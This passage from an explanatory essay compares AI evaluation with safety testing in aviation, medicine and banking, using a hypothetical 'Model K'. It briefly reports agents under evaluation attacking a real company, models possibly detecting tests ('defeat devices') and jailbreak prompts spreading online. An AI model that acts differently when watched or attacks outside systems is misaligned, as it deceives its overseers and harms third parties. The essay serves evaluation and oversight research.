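Kumar and colleagues warn against calculating failure rates from their registry for the same reason. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends heavily on who reports what. In the full registry, 92 of 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild caused harm, compared with two of 199 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed responsibly. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share from 24% to 40%. NASA's voluntary aviation safety reports similarly can't be used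 to measure how often incidents happen.

Developers could supply the missing denominator for failure rates by publishing the number of conversations, or hours of agent work, for each product. If they consider those numbers commercial secrets, a regulator could collect them confidentially.

Reports can be useful even without a denominator. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to an American database helped reveal the problem, which led to a warning and new dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17.

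### Containing the test

Researchers who infect volunteers with typhoid keep antibiotics ready and turn away people who handle food at work. AI evaluators need comparable precautions because an agent can affect people outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked a real company.

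As a precaution, evaluators can replace the tools that an agent could use to do damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that Nubank, a financial company, does this when it tests its customer-service agents. Tools that would change something return invented responses, while tools that only look up information may stay live. The tests have caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers, but they can't show what the agent's actions would do to Nubank's real systems. Williams and colleagues face the same trade-off when they use a second model to imitate outside systems.

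Challenge trials also give up some realism for safety, since doctors treat the disease early. In AI evaluation, less realism adds a problem, because an artificial environment may help a model recognize the test.

Evaluators could first test their barriers with a harmless program that tries to reach the internet. They also need a plan for when the barriers fail. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would determine which models and safeguards were involved, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

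### Where the analogy weakens

A bridge changes slowly, but a developer can alter a model, its instructions or its tools at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Older fields have also relied on evidence from one version of a system to justify using another. Boeing argued that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, although the new version differed in important ways. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes this argument as part of the background to the airliner's fatal crashes. AI developers have an advantage because their evidence accumulates quickly. If Model K had 10 million conversations a month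 and graders could check them all, a day without a failure would put an upper bound of about one in 100,000 on its failure rate.

Copies of a model are unlikely to fail independently, because they all have the same weights, the numbers learned in training. Evaluators can therefore learn about all of them by testing one, whereas two valves from the same factory may differ. But a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Model K might go for weeks without a leak, then have thousands in an afternoon because somebody posted a successful prompt online. Engineers account for shared failures with a common-cause factor, and banks use a correlation. AI evaluators would need records of many such clusters of failures to estimate either one.

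Repeated runs of a test are also related. If Model K's 600 runs were independent, the interval for its failure rate under pressure would be about 11% to 17%. The report's interval is wider because it assumes a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, so the 600 runs give only as much information as about 90 independent ones.

A steel beam behaves the same whether or not an engineer is testing it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), named after the software some carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, argues that evaluators must now assume a model may be trying to detect the test. Some banks also appear to adjust to testing by raising their capital ratios for the date of a stress test.

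Attackers can also change how often a severe condition occurs. Suppose people put Model K under the tested pressure in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and those conversations produce about three of its 12 failures. If people learn that the method works and use it ten times as often, the overall rate rises to about 37 per 100,000, roughly three times the forecast, even though the model hasn't changed.

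Penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems, is a closer precedent for AI evaluation than testing a beam. Brundage and colleagues point out that an easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a determined government would fail too.

*Known mechanisms.* Calculating an acceleration factor requires understanding how heat or wear causes a failure. Weidinger and colleagues write that a generative model can produce different outputs from the same input, and that its outputs are difficult to trace to design choices. The systems are also open-ended, so evaluators can't easily list everything people will use them for. Drug researchers have a milder version of this problem. They can't reliably predict torsades from the QT interval, so they keep looking for cases after approval. AI evaluators can also count failures without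 understanding their causes, but they have much less basis for converting a stress result into a failure rate.

### The case for borrowing and the doubts

Weidinger and colleagues argue that generative AI, though unusual, should still be held to the standards of other industries. They want evaluators to measure performance in real use, revise their measurements as they learn, and build lasting institutions to do the work. One of their examples is car safety, where the industry first blamed drivers for accidents, then began to measure how well a car protects its occupants. European rules later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

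The history supports their case, but it doesn't isolate the effect of testing. They cite an official estimate that some 613,000 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts, recalls and enforceable standards also arrived in that period, and testing might have saved far fewer lives if nobody had been required to act on the results.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that testing a model can show that it is safe. In their view, safety depends on the whole system of people, organizations and technology, and accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. They object to multiplying small, assumed failure probabilities until the risk looks negligible. They also criticize audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce harm, which they call "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

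Model K's approval step supports this argument. An employee who has to approve hundreds of files a day may start approving them all without looking. If the testers paid attention, the assistant would pass the company's test of the approval step, but confidential files would still leak in a busy office.

But Kroll and colleagues still want AI companies to copy the organizational habits of safer industries, such as giving safety staff senior roles and investigating near misses. They call good test results necessary but not sufficient. Checking forecasts after release would answer part of their complaint about rituals, because it could show that a test doesn't work.

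Brundage and colleagues draw on fields including food safety, consumer products, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing, but don't treat any of them as a model to copy in every respect. Aviation has an exceptional safety record, yet its American regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors must be independent of the companies they assess. Model K's report wouldn't meet that standard, because the company chose the scenarios, ran the tests and graded the results.
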